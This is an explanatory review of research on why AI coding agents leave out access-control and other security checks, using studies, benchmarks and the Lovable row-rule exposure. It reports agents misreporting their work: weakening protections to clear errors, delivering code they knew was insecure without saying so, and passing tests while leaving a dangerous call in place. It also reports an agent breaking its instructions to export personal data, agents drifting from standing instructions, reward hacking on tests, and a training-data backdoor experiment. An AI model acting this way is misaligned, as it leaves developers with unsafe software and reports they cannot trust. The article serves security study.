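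Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* says that its researchers had expected many missing ownership checks. But in the small applications, the models consistently added the right check in straightforward cases, such as preventing someone from editing another user's post. Authorization flaws made up 22 of the 196 findings (11%) in those applications and 66 of 238 (28%) in the large system, where they were the most common type of flaw. In a typical failure, a user who managed one discussion board could also edit another.

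Xint attributes the difference to application size. In a small application, an ownership check is next to the code it protects, while in a large one the same rule may apply to hundreds of endpoints and depend on both the user's role and the state of the record. This explanation is reasonable and matches Tenzai's experience with complex rules, but one large system can't confirm it, especially a rewritten one whose older design may have caused some of the flaws. The percentages are also shares of all findings, so they depend on how many other problems the scanner reported.

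The study is also unclear about how the team verified its findings. The team writes in one passage that it proved all 434 exploitable, and in another that it checked them against the code without running live exploits. Xint sells the scanner that produced the findings.

Given these results, Larkfield could fairly safely leave the rule "customers see only their own orders" to an agent, but it would need to review "regional managers see the orders of their own depots, except those under investigation" much more closely.

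### Lovable and the missing row rules

The best-known failure in applications already in public use involved row rules on sites built with Lovable, a platform that requires no technical training. Lovable connects its customers' sites to Supabase, a database service. A visitor's browser contacts the database directly with a key that is public by design, so the row rules have to protect private data.

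On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer found that a site built with Lovable exposed its table of users because access rules were missing. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a scan the next day of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase, which found 303 inadequately protected endpoints in 170 of the projects (10.3%). *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the exposed data included names, email addresses, financial information and secret keys for AI services.

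Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but a software engineer elsewhere independently reported the same weakness in April. The scan covered only home pages, so it could have missed tables that an application uses after sign-in. The showcase also wasn't a random sample of Lovable's sites, so the 10.3% may not be the rate for all of them.

Lovable responded in April with a security scanner. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a row rule existed, not whether the rule was correct. A rule that lets everyone read every row would pass. When Palmer returned to the original site in May, its rules restricted signed-in users, but visitors who hadn't signed in could read the data and add records. Like the domain check that admitted Ben, the rules handled the expected case but not a missing value.

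The official record, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), classifies the flaw as incorrect authorization and marks it as disputed. Lovable objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a Spanish copy of the record, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and still included the objection after an update in April 2026.

Lovable's defence has some merit because only the owner knows which tables should be public, but the company's marketing weakens that defence. Albergotti quotes Lovable telling users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", although it also suggested a human security review for sensitive data. A customer who has never heard of row-level security can't meaningfully take responsibility for it. Palmer believed that many of the affected developers didn't know their data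 was exposed. If so, these were silent omissions on a large scale, but the scan can't show how many rules the agent left out and how many the customers removed or misconfigured.

The design was also hard to secure. Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer of SentinelOne, told Albergotti that web applications should avoid giving users direct access to the database. He thought the odds of securing such access correctly were "extremely low". If a server fetches the data instead, it can limit what each user receives.

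Outside scans of this kind are hard to interpret because an open page is a flaw only if its owner meant to restrict it, and a scan can't determine that. Later, in May 2026, the company Red Access reported finding sensitive data in applications from several such platforms. Base44, one of the platforms, told Axios that the owners of two of the applications had made them public on purpose (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). Lovable and Base44 both complained that they hadn't received the addresses they needed to investigate.

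### Agents compared with human developers

The audit, Tenzai's test and the Lovable scan had no comparison group of similar applications written by people. They show that agent-built applications often have serious permission flaws, but not that developers would have made fewer.

The audit found broken access control in 64.0% of applications and cites a figure of 3.74% from OWASP's statistics. The researchers warn against comparing the two directly, because OWASP's data covers different applications and comes from different detection methods. Four AI audits per application will find flaws that a routine scan misses, whoever wrote the code.

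Human developers leave out permission checks too. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark from 46 real access-control flaws in six widely used web applications. While repairing one of them, a 2023 flaw in the data-processing tool Apache InLong, a language model happened to close a second access-control hole that had gone unnoticed for more than three years. Developers also left out checks in the open multi-tenant applications that Wiz found in its 2023 scan.

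The closest thing to a matched comparison covers single functions rather than whole applications. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects and had three families of models write each one again from its description. In Python, a security scanner flagged 5.6% of the human functions and 8.0% of those from OpenAI's model. The models' code also had more findings than the human code in Java, and more severe ones in both languages. In C, however, the human code had more of the high-severity findings, mostly memory-handling errors.

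Matching the code function by function makes this a fairer comparison of authors than the others, but it shows little about permissions. Whether a function that returns an order is safe can depend on whether the route in front of it checks the user. Help Net Security noted in its report on DryRun's test that pattern-based scanners don't trace whether such a check is connected. The main comparison also used older models that wrote single functions, not agents that built applications.

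*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 accepted pull requests from agents with the same number from people, which is closer to real work. It examined how complex the changes were and how likely they were to cause defects, but did not examine access control.

A fair test would give agents and human developers the same description of an application, then have auditors check the results for the same permission rules without knowing who built each one. It would also have to specify which people to compare the agents with. Larkfield could ask an experienced developer to build its dashboard, so its agent should be compared with that developer. Many of Lovable's customers don't have that option, and their applications might not exist without the agent.

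## Why agents leave the checks out

A missing check looks the same in the finished code whether the agent never thought of it, forgot it, or removed it to get rid of an error. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* tried to tell these cases apart for the 1,186 vulnerabilities in its audit. Two researchers read the faulty code, its change history and any nearby comments, and each described in their own words how the flaw arose. They then merged their descriptions into eight failure modes.

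| Failure mode | What happens | Vulnerabilities | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | Safe code needs a rule that the request doesn't state | 658 (55.5%) | 58% |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent designs for a demonstration, not for real use | 174 (14.7%) | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A rule reaches some parts of the code but not others | 110 (9.3%) | 66% |
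| Function-fix side effects | A repair weakens a protection to make an error go away | 100 (8.4%) | 77% |
| User-dependent security | The agent leaves a safety step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 (6.1%) | 67% |
| Forgotten obligations | Temporary code goes public unfinished | 50 (4.2%) | 90% |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 (1.1%) | Not reported |
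| Insecure instructions | The request itself asks for an unsafe design | 9 (0.8%) | 100% |

The counts cover all types of vulnerability. Broken access control is one of the main results of five modes: hidden rules, demo-oriented design, incomplete propagation, function fixes and forgotten obligations.

The smaller categories include some odd cases. In one project, the agent protected a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet, as the project's instruction file specified. In another, the agent called an encryption function that doesn't exist. Error handling hid the failure, so the application kept storing its secrets without effective encryption. In a third, the agent wrote a feature that exported database backups and expected the user to keep the files out of the public code repository, but the user published them with the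 password hashes included.

The two researchers mostly agreed on the causes, but they could inspect only what the repositories had preserved, which usually didn't include the user's conversation with the agent. They acknowledge that they therefore undercounted insecure instructions. They may also have overcounted hidden rules, because if a user had typed "skip the login check for now" in an unsaved chat, the code could look as if the user had never mentioned the check.

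### Repeating the requests under other conditions

The same study tested some of these explanations. The researchers chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each application to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to write the same function again. They covered every failure mode except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce.

The baseline agent ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models, with default settings and a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven configurations changed one thing. None of the prompts revealed the missing rule. With three attempts per configuration, there were 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs. The researchers then judged by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had returned.

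| Configuration | Flaw returned, all 70 targets | Flaw returned, 22 hidden-rule targets |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 of 210 (25.7%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) |
| Prompt adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 of 210 (11.0%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) |
| Agent has a ready-made set of security instructions | 25 of 210 (11.9%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |
| Prompt adds a request for well-structured code | 48 of 210 (22.9%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) |
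| Prompt tells the agent to review its changes | 50 of 210 (23.8%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 of 210 (26.2%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 of 210 (39.5%) | 27 of 66 (40.9%) |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 of 210 (45.7%) | 24 of 66 (36.4%) |

Each target was a place where an agent had already failed, and the researchers looked only for the original flaw, so the percentages don't measure how often agents omit checks in ordinary work. Chance also played a part, since the three identical attempts had different outcomes in 22% of the combinations of target and configuration. Still, half of the 70 flaws returned in at least three of the eight configurations, and no configuration prevented all 70.

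### Specification failures and the limits of ability

Adding "ready for production" to the prompt cut the hidden-rule failures from 16 to 4 of 66, with the same model and task, even though the phrase contains no security rule. So in most of those cases, the model could work out that the code needed the missing protection and could write it, but didn't when given the short prompt. These were specification failures, while the remaining four could be of either kind.

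The phrase may work by changing how the agent interprets the job. A casual one-sentence request could as easily come from someone who wants a prototype as from someone about to put customers' data online. If this explanation is right, Larkfield's developer would get better results by saying that the dashboard is for real use, even without listing any rules.

The detailed technical prompt had the opposite effect and raised the overall rate by 20 points. The researchers concluded from the agents' records of their work that the extra detail made the agents follow the request more literally and rely less on their own judgment about security. A developer who specifies the routes, libraries and database fields could therefore get fewer unstated checks than one who writes a single sentence. But the researchers deliberately left the access rule out of the detailed prompt, so the result isn't evidence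 against detailed prompts that include it.

Using a more capable model helped only up to a point. Luna, the weakest model, reintroduced far more flaws than Terra, but Sol, the strongest, did no better than Terra. Each configuration changed only one thing, so Luna never received the "production" prompt, and it's unclear whether it couldn't write the missing checks or was just less likely to add them without being asked.

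Other studies find large differences between weak and strong models. In *SPLASH* (2026), which tests whether working programs are also secure, 11 openly available models left between 24% and 60% of their working programs insecure. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, the figures were 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, describes a "knowledge–actuation gap" in which models usually have the relevant security knowledge but fail to apply much of it when they write working code that has to resist attack. According to the review, more security vocabulary alone won't close the gap in whole applications, because building one also tests the model's ability to construct software. Some omissions will therefore remain even after someone states the rule.

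### Rules that reach only part of the code

In one of the audited applications, the agent wrote a check that rejected requests without a valid key and applied it to a new group of routes. It left eleven older routes open, although it could clearly implement the rule. Agents also add new routes that bypass a check the rest of the application already uses. Checks applied in only some of the places that needed them caused 110 of the vulnerabilities.

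Access rules are unusually easy to apply incompletely because their code is spread across so many files. In *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) marked the security code in nine large Java systems, including Signal's messaging server. They reviewed more than two million lines by hand over about six months. Access control, in which they include authentication, appeared in 13.9% of each system's files on average and in 39.8% of the files in one system. Cryptography, the next most scattered feature, appeared in 7.1%.

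Most pieces of access-control code were also very short, with a median length of one line. In 56.6% of places, the code used functions that the project's developers had written. An agent that searches for a well-known security library would miss many of these places and would have to learn what the project's own functions do. Hermann and colleagues studied existing checks in mature software, so their figures explain why a missing line is easy to overlook but don't measure how often agents overlook one.

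A small calculation shows why scattering matters. Suppose an agent has to add a check separately to each of *n* routes and succeeds on each with probability *p*. If the successes are independent, the probability that it protects them all is

P(all protected) = *pⁿ*

If the agent has a 99% success rate on each of the 80 routes in Larkfield's dashboard, the chance that it protects all of them is 0.99^80 ≈ 0.45, so it would leave at least one route open more than half the time. Real omissions come in groups, like the 11 older routes, so the exact figure is unreliable. But a single check that every request has to pass would reduce *n* from 80 to 1.

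Rules can also get lost from one request to the next. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) turned 792 coding tasks into 2,376 short conversations, each with three requests. Each conversation in the resulting benchmark, MT-Sec, ends with the same goal as the original task, so the same tests of function and security apply to both. Depending on the conversation, the user adds functions step by step, changes an earlier request, or asks for the code to be reorganised.

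In the paper's tests across 32 models and three agents, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell by 20 to 27 percentage points, even for the best models. The share fell most when the user added functions step by step. The table shows this case for GPT-5, alone and inside Aider, an open-source coding agent.

| | GPT-5, one request | GPT-5, three requests | Aider with GPT-5, one request | Aider with GPT-5, three requests |
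|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and secure | 51.4% | 34.9% | 53.0% | 25.7% |
| Correct but insecure | 10.9% | 11.9% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Insecure share of the correct programs | 17% | 25% | 22% | 37% |

The second row hardly changes, so most of the drop came from programs that no longer worked, which a developer would notice. The last row, calculated from the other two, is more relevant to silent omissions. It shows that a larger share of the programs that still worked was insecure. This comparison is rough, because the programs that worked after three requests may not have solved the same tasks as those that worked after one.

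Models seem to have trouble combining a series of changes to the same program, which is how people normally work with a coding agent. On one part of the benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini produced correct and secure code for 56.8% of single requests, but for only 38.7% of requests that followed two related ones. The length of the conversation doesn't explain the drop, because the figure was 58% for requests that followed two unrelated ones.

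In one example, OpenAI's o3 wrote a chat log from a single request and limited both the number and the size of messages. When it built the same log over three requests, it left out the size limit. A small model, Qwen3 8B, failed to meet a requirement that was stated. The last request told it to reject insecure algorithms, but its code accepted them.

Rawal and colleagues also had six models edit existing code instead of rewriting it in full, as coding agents often do. The share of working but insecure programs rose for all six models. For o4-mini, it rose from 14.5% to 19.2%. However, these models are more than a year old. The researchers also automatically approved every action the three agents proposed, which led to some tool errors that a person might have stopped.

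### Repairs that remove a check

The audit attributes 100 vulnerabilities to repairs that got rid of an error by weakening a protection. In one application, sign-in through the database service Supabase had stopped working. The agent added a second login route with a fixed username and password written into the code, which restored the user's access but would also have let in anyone else who knew the password.

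People complain when an access check wrongly refuses them, but not when it wrongly admits them. An agent that works by fixing visible errors will therefore tend to loosen the rules.

Suppose Larkfield adds a phone app with its own client ID. Tokens from the app fail the dashboard's audience check, and the developer asks the agent to fix the error. The safe fix is to add the app's client ID to the accepted audiences. Deleting the audience check would also fix the error, and everyone at Larkfield could then sign in from both devices.

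This failure mode had the highest baseline rate in the replay experiment, where the flaw returned in 13 of 27 runs. The "production" prompt and the security instructions each reduced this to 7. The experiment covered only nine targets, but a general request for quality seems to help less against an immediate error than against a rule the agent hadn't considered.

### Temporary code that stays

Another agent wrote a login route that looked up a user by email address and signed them in without checking a password. The database didn't yet have a password field, so the agent wrote "For now, just log them in" in a comment that said to add the check later. The application went public without the check. The audit found 50 such forgotten obligations and rated 90% of them high or critical in severity, the largest share of any mode with more than a handful of cases.

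Demo-oriented design is more common, with 174 vulnerabilities. In these cases, by contrast, nobody planned to return to the code. One application converted its users' OAuth tokens to base64, a standard text encoding that anyone can reverse, and stored them in the browser. A comment described this as encryption for a demo.

The replay results fit this difference. Telling the agent that the code was for production cut demo-oriented flaws from 13 to 5 of 42 runs, presumably because it contradicted the agent's assumption about the code's purpose. Flaws from forgotten obligations recurred in 6 of 21 runs at baseline, and at the same rate with the stronger model, the security instructions, and the requests for well-structured code and for a review. Only the "production" prompt lowered the rate, to 3 of 21, which could reflect a change in a single target.

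Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, measured how long problems in AI-written code last. They traced 302,600 commits by AI tools in popular open-source projects and found that 22.7% of the tracked problems were still there in the latest version. Most of the problems (89.3%) concerned style or maintainability. The problems were found by automatic scanners, which are poor at noticing missing permission checks, so those omissions may last longer.

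*TODO* (2026) examined 81 code comments in which developers admitted to problems with AI-generated code. In 17, they had left a required function unfinished, and in another 17 they had put off testing. The sample is small, but it shows that people also postpone this work. Developers can search for these comments later, but they won't find one for a rule that nobody thought of.

### Examples that lack the check

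Agents read existing code before adding to it, and that code may be insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects agents by giving them identical tasks and changing only the security of the surrounding code.

In 96 of the tasks, the agent had to build a small web service in a folder next to unrelated services that it didn't need to read. Compared with having no neighbouring services, the share of correct and secure results fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the neighbours were insecure and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

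The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to fill in a missing piece of code and the project had similar code elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. The average gap for five models was 35.4 percentage points. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed it, although in the web services the warning also made them copy fewer protections.

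Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents to explain their insecure code. In 76.5% of cases, the agent said it had followed similar code elsewhere in the project that was equally insecure. Explanations given after the fact may be wrong, but the controlled comparison supports these.

At Larkfield, an agent asked for a new page may therefore copy an old one that has no session check. The evidence for access rules is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because the large gap comes from memory errors in C and C++. Faulty authorization was one of seven types of flaw in the web services, but it wasn't among the three that spread most strongly from neighbouring code.

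Insecure training material is harder to establish as a cause. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review, found ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure generated code. Most of this evidence is correlational. In one controlled experiment, researchers planted malicious examples in a model's training data, and the planted code reappeared in its output when a trigger was present. This shows that training examples can cause insecure output, but not that ordinary login tutorials do.

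It is still plausible that models learned to write insecure sign-in code from insecure examples. Google's own sample once lacked a state value, and so did all of GPT-4's OAuth programs, though nobody seems to have shown that the sample led to the omission in those programs. Insecure examples also can't fully explain the missing checks, because in the replay experiment the model added protections when told that the code was for production, which it wouldn't have done if it had learned only insecure patterns.

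### Tests that pass without the check

An agent usually decides it has finished when the code runs and the tests pass. Functional tests rarely include a user who should be denied access. In one of the silent failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed, the agent was supposed to stop a program from passing a user's input to the operating system as a command. It limited the input's length, renamed some variables and left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they contained only harmless input.

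Agents add more of the missing checks when the tests cover security. In a side experiment, Rawal and colleagues gave Aider the benchmark's own tests and let it retry after a failure. When Aider used o3 and added functions step by step, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 37.8% to 78.1% after one retry and to 92.7% after up to three. Aider was graded on the same tests it had been given, and some of the gain came from repairing broken functions, but it could evidently write most of the protections once a failed test showed they were missing.

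A stronger version of this explanation is that training teaches models to leave the checks out. Developers often reward coding models for passing tests, so a model could learn that adding protections the tests don't check brings no reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) warns that a model trained to pass benchmark tests may still write vulnerable code, but it didn't measure this.

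*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) trained models with a reward that combined passing tests with one of several security scores. Every model's reward rose during training, but the models' security on new tasks differed sharply. With two of the scores, a small model eventually got worse on new tasks while its training reward kept rising. The choice of reward therefore affects security, but every reward included a security score, so the experiment can't show what happens when training rewards only passing tests.

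### Agents that put security above their instructions

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found that some agents resist dropping a security measure when told to. This would be surprising if training had taught agents to care only about visible function.

Researchers gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In a payment service, for example, the instruction was to save time by relying on a stored sign-in result instead of rechecking the user's token before sensitive operations. In some runs, the researchers also added code comments in favour of the opposite choice.

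With comments in favour of security, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction increasingly often, and by the ninth task it rechecked the token in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 almost always followed the instruction. In another test, the instruction was to write service passwords directly into the code, and both GPT-5 mini and Haiku increasingly disobeyed when there were comments against this. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured convenience or speed, the models mostly followed the instruction.

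This is evidence against the idea that agents always put function first, but the preference appeared mainly when comments in the code supported it. Without the comments, Haiku rarely broke its instructions. GPT-5 mini still sometimes failed to include the passwords, but a second check found no sign that it had done so on purpose. A missing audience check is different because usually neither the request nor the code mentions one, so an agent may be willing to protect the dashboard and still not think of the check.

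The preference also varies between models. Under pressure from comments, Grok exported personal data without anonymising it, although its instructions forbade this. Saebo and colleagues used small, somewhat artificial projects with only two options for each choice, so their rates may not apply to ordinary work.

### Omissions the agent knew about

The target flaw returned in 434 runs of the replay experiment. The researchers read the agent's record of its work in each run and found that in 90 (20.7%), the agent had explicitly recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix.

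"Silently" therefore needs some care. A missing domain restriction at Larkfield could come about in three ways.

| Situation | What the agent does | Silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised | It never considers that anyone with a Google account can enter | Yes |
| Recognised but undisclosed | It notes the problem while working, then reports only that sign-in works | Yes |
| Disclosed but unfixed | It tells the developer that anyone with a Google account can enter | No |

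The study doesn't divide the 90 runs into disclosed and undisclosed. The other 344 may not all be unrecognised, since the records contain only what the agent wrote down. Code comments are a borderline form of disclosure, because a developer who reviews every line will see a comment beside the login code, but a Lovable customer who never opens the code won't.

Agents rarely mention vulnerabilities in their code in their final messages to the user. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the vulnerability in 11.8% of the final messages that accompanied vulnerable code, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the researchers asked three of the agents whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents named the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases.

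*Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar figure. Models reviewed 89 of their own programs, all mathematically proven to be vulnerable, and recognised 70 of them (78.7%) as vulnerable. This is weaker evidence, because a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

Most of the gap between 69.9% and the rare warnings probably consists of flaws that the agent could have recognised but didn't look for. An agent can find a flaw on review without having noticed it while writing the code, so these results don't show that agents hide what they know. Agents' confidence doesn't help find these flaws either, since in *SPLASH* their uncertainty about their own edits was slightly worse than chance at identifying the insecure ones.

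Telling an agent to review its changes doesn't always help. In the replay experiment, hidden-rule failures stayed at 16 of 66 with that instruction. The instruction was part of the original request, whereas Sun and colleagues asked a separate question after the work was done. The flaws also differed. A reviewer can often see a memory error in the code itself, but has to know who should have access to notice that the wrong people have it.

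The vibe-coding researchers want to stop an agent from finishing while a risk is unresolved, rather than let it just leave a comment. That makes sense for a protocol rule such as the audience check, which the agent can write itself, but for a policy rule, such as whether contractors may enter, the agent should tell the developer.

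## Giving the agent written security requirements

If an agent omits a check because it didn't infer that the code needed one, the obvious remedy is to state the requirement. Developers can do this in several ways, which differ in who has to know the rules.

| Form | What the agent receives | Who has to know the rules |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | A request to make the code secure | The model |
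| Pasted standard | Rules copied from a published document | The document's authors |
| Instruction file | Rules in a project file that the agent reads before each task | The development team |
| Retrieved requirements | Rules that a tool selects for the task | The authors of the collection |
| Self-audit | A request to compare the finished code with a list of rules | Whoever wrote the list |

Developers seldom use instruction files for security. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files, of which 14.8% had security-related content. In another collection, about 4.4% of the instructions were about security.

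### How much a general reminder helps

BaxBench, a test of server applications written by language models, compares a general security reminder with a detailed one. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each to be built in 14 frameworks across six programming languages. The benchmark runs each program in an isolated container, tests its functions, and then tries real attacks on it. A program counts as working and secure only if it passes every functional test and no attack succeeds.

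BaxBench tests three prompts. One has no security reminder, one includes an instruction to follow security best practices, and one lists the weaknesses that the tests check for. BaxBench calls the last prompt unrealistic, because a developer would have to anticipate every vulnerability, and uses it to estimate the most that prompting can achieve. The table shows the published results for Claude Opus 4.5, as Farinha quotes them, with the last column calculated from the other two.

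| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Names the tested weaknesses | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

The most detailed prompt raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 12.5 percentage points, and the general reminder accounted for about 10 of those points. Naming the weaknesses made the working programs more secure, but fewer programs worked, which cancelled much of the benefit.

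*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) concludes from several studies that naming the weakness consistently works better than a general instruction. It reports that telling the model to act as a security-conscious developer reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56%, and guidance on specific weaknesses reduced them by up to 77%. These figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't measure the difference between the two methods. BaxBench supports the conclusion when only security is measured, but the advantage is small when the program also has to work. In SusVibes, a benchmark of larger coding tasks, hints about the weakness didn't solve the problem.

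### A standard pasted into the prompt

*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested written security requirements on login code. Five coding assistants each built a small Python web application with a landing page, registration, a password login, and a dashboard for signed-in users. The assistants were Google Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the free version of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3, and GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Sonnet 4.6.

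The researchers used four levels of guidance:

- **Basic.** The prompt described the pages and didn't mention security.
- **Secure.** The prompt added the single word "secure".
- **NIST.** The prompt also included a list of rules from SP 800-63B, NIST's guideline on authentication. Google's NotebookLM, a tool for questioning documents, had extracted the rules.
- **Reprompting.** The assistant received the rules again, listed which ones its code met fully, partly or not at all, and then revised the code.

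The NIST rules covered areas such as password length, limits on failed logins, session timeouts and cookie settings. The researchers checked the source code by hand against a list of controls. They also tested the running applications for unlimited password guessing, reusable session cookies, forged requests and missing security headers, which are instructions a server sends to the browser with each page.

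The table shows how many of the five assistants included each of seven controls.

| Control | In the NIST text? | Basic | Secure | NIST | Reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout after failed logins | Yes, as a limit on attempts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Maximum session length | Yes | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Timeout after inactivity | Yes | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Cookie setting that limits use from other sites | Yes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
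| Maximum password length | Yes | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Protection against cross-site request forgery | No | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Header that limits which scripts may run | No | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the word "secure" to the prompt changed little, but when the agent was given written rules, it built most of the controls they named. Larkfield would need the session controls even if it used "Sign in with Google", because the dashboard manages its own sessions.

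The basic prompt already asked for a "production-ready" application, and that phrase sharply reduced omissions in the replay experiment. Here, however, no assistant given the basic prompt added a lockout or an inactivity timeout. The phrase may lead a model to protect access without leading it to add every standard login control.

Agents protected against forged requests more often when given the NIST text, even though the text doesn't mention this protection. Singh and colleagues suggest that stronger models can apply one framework's guidance to related controls. But Antigravity and Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 never added this protection, and checking their code against the NIST list couldn't reveal that it was missing.

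The text also leaves the developer to choose one of three assurance levels. The lowest allows a password alone and recommends that users sign in again every 30 days. The higher levels require two factors and more frequent sign-ins. None of the prompts specified a level, so an assistant that left out a second factor wasn't necessarily breaking the rules.

Copilot with Sonnet 4.6 ended sessions after 24 hours when given the "secure" prompt, but let them last 30 days when given the NIST text. The longer limit follows the standard's advice for its lowest level, but would probably be worse for a staff dashboard with payroll pages. Larkfield would have to choose a level before the standard could determine the timeout.

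### Whether repeated prompting is "strictly required"

Singh and colleagues conclude that a single prompt with the NIST rules is inadequate and that repeated prompting is "strictly required" for comprehensive security. All five assistants had their highest total scores after the self-audit, which is some evidence that the audit helped.

However, the study produced only 20 applications, one for each combination of assistant and prompt. The audit changed nothing in five of the table's seven rows, and in the other two it added the control to one more application. Rerunning the same prompt might have had the same effect, since identical attempts sometimes had different outcomes in the replay experiment.

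Singh and colleagues' design can't distinguish a reliable improvement from a lucky second attempt. *Poster* (2026), a study of security guidance for eight models, reduced this problem by running every prompt five times. It also subtracted the number of programs that became less secure from the number that improved.

The audit also gave the assistant another chance to work on the code. The researchers didn't compare the audit with a plain second attempt, or with one longer prompt that named forged requests and security headers. It's also unclear which code the assistant revised, because the audit prompt referred to "previously generated code" but every prompt reportedly ran in a fresh session.

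Even if the effect is real, the audit wasn't enough, since two assistants still left out protection against forged requests. The evidence supports trying a self-audit, but it doesn't show that one is necessary.

Some of the scoring is also debatable. The list counts "explicit salt generation" as a separate control. A salt is random data that makes identical passwords look different in storage. Several applications lost the point even though they used a Python library that adds a salt automatically. The live test for forged requests targeted a password-change page, which none of the prompts had asked for.

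Singh and colleagues leave OAuth to future research, so their study can't show whether pasting in a standard would get an agent to write the audience check.

### Requirements selected for each task

A complete security standard can contain hundreds of rules, most of them irrelevant to any one request. Farinha tested a system that selects requirements from a manual as the agent starts work.

1. An organisation assigns the application one of three risk levels, based on its exposure, the sensitivity of its data and the possible impact of a failure. Farinha used the middle level throughout.
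2. The agent contacts a server through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to use outside tools. It sends the task description, the type of work and the risk level.
3. The server matches words in the task to groups of requirements, such as those for input validation, and drops any that don't apply at that level.
4. The agent receives the requirements with their identifiers, along with related controls and the evidence a reviewer should expect. The answer contains no ready-made code.
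5. The agent writes the program and usually cites the identifiers in comments.

One task asked for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. The server returned 15 basic requirements and eight broader objectives. The agent then refused any position in the sequence above 100,000 so that a huge request couldn't tie up the computer. The requirement it cited was about controlled failure and didn't mention a limit, so the agent still had to work out the specific rule.

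The server's answers were between 45,000 and 76,000 characters long. In 41 of the 59 sessions in one experiment, Claude Code saved the answer to a file and read only part of it. Farinha also didn't check whether the server had selected the right requirements, so Claude Code could have missed a rule because the server left it out or because it was in the unread part of the file.

### Security improved more than working code

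Farinha's larger experiment used the benchmark from *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's 307 tasks describe small programs in plain language, and each has both functional and security tests. A security test specifies an attack and the result that the attack must not achieve, but it accepts any effective defence.

It is often impossible to tell from the program's output whether the defence worked. In Patir and colleagues' example, two programs return the same empty result for a forbidden file path, but only one tried to open the file. A language model therefore judges security from the code, its output and a record of which lines ran.

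Suppose an agent writes one program for each of *N* tasks. Let *F* be the set of tasks whose programs pass all functional tests, and *S* the set whose programs pass all security tests. The benchmark's three main scores are

functional = |*F*| / *N*  secure = |*S*| / *N*  joint = |*F* ∩ *S*| / *N*

In Patir and colleagues' tests of ten models, even the strongest had a joint score below 15% in every language, although its functional score reached nearly 39% in Python. Three coding agents didn't reliably do better, and two of them didn't outperform a comparable model that wrote its answer directly.

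Farinha gave 59 randomly selected Python tasks to Claude Code with Opus 4.7, once with the requirements and once without.

| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| Passes all functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| Passes both | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

The security gain is unlikely to be due to chance. With the requirements, 23 tasks went from failing at least one security test to passing them all, and three went the other way. Programs written with the requirements passed 30 of the 34 tests for access to forbidden files, up from 16, and all nine tests for forged log entries, up from none.

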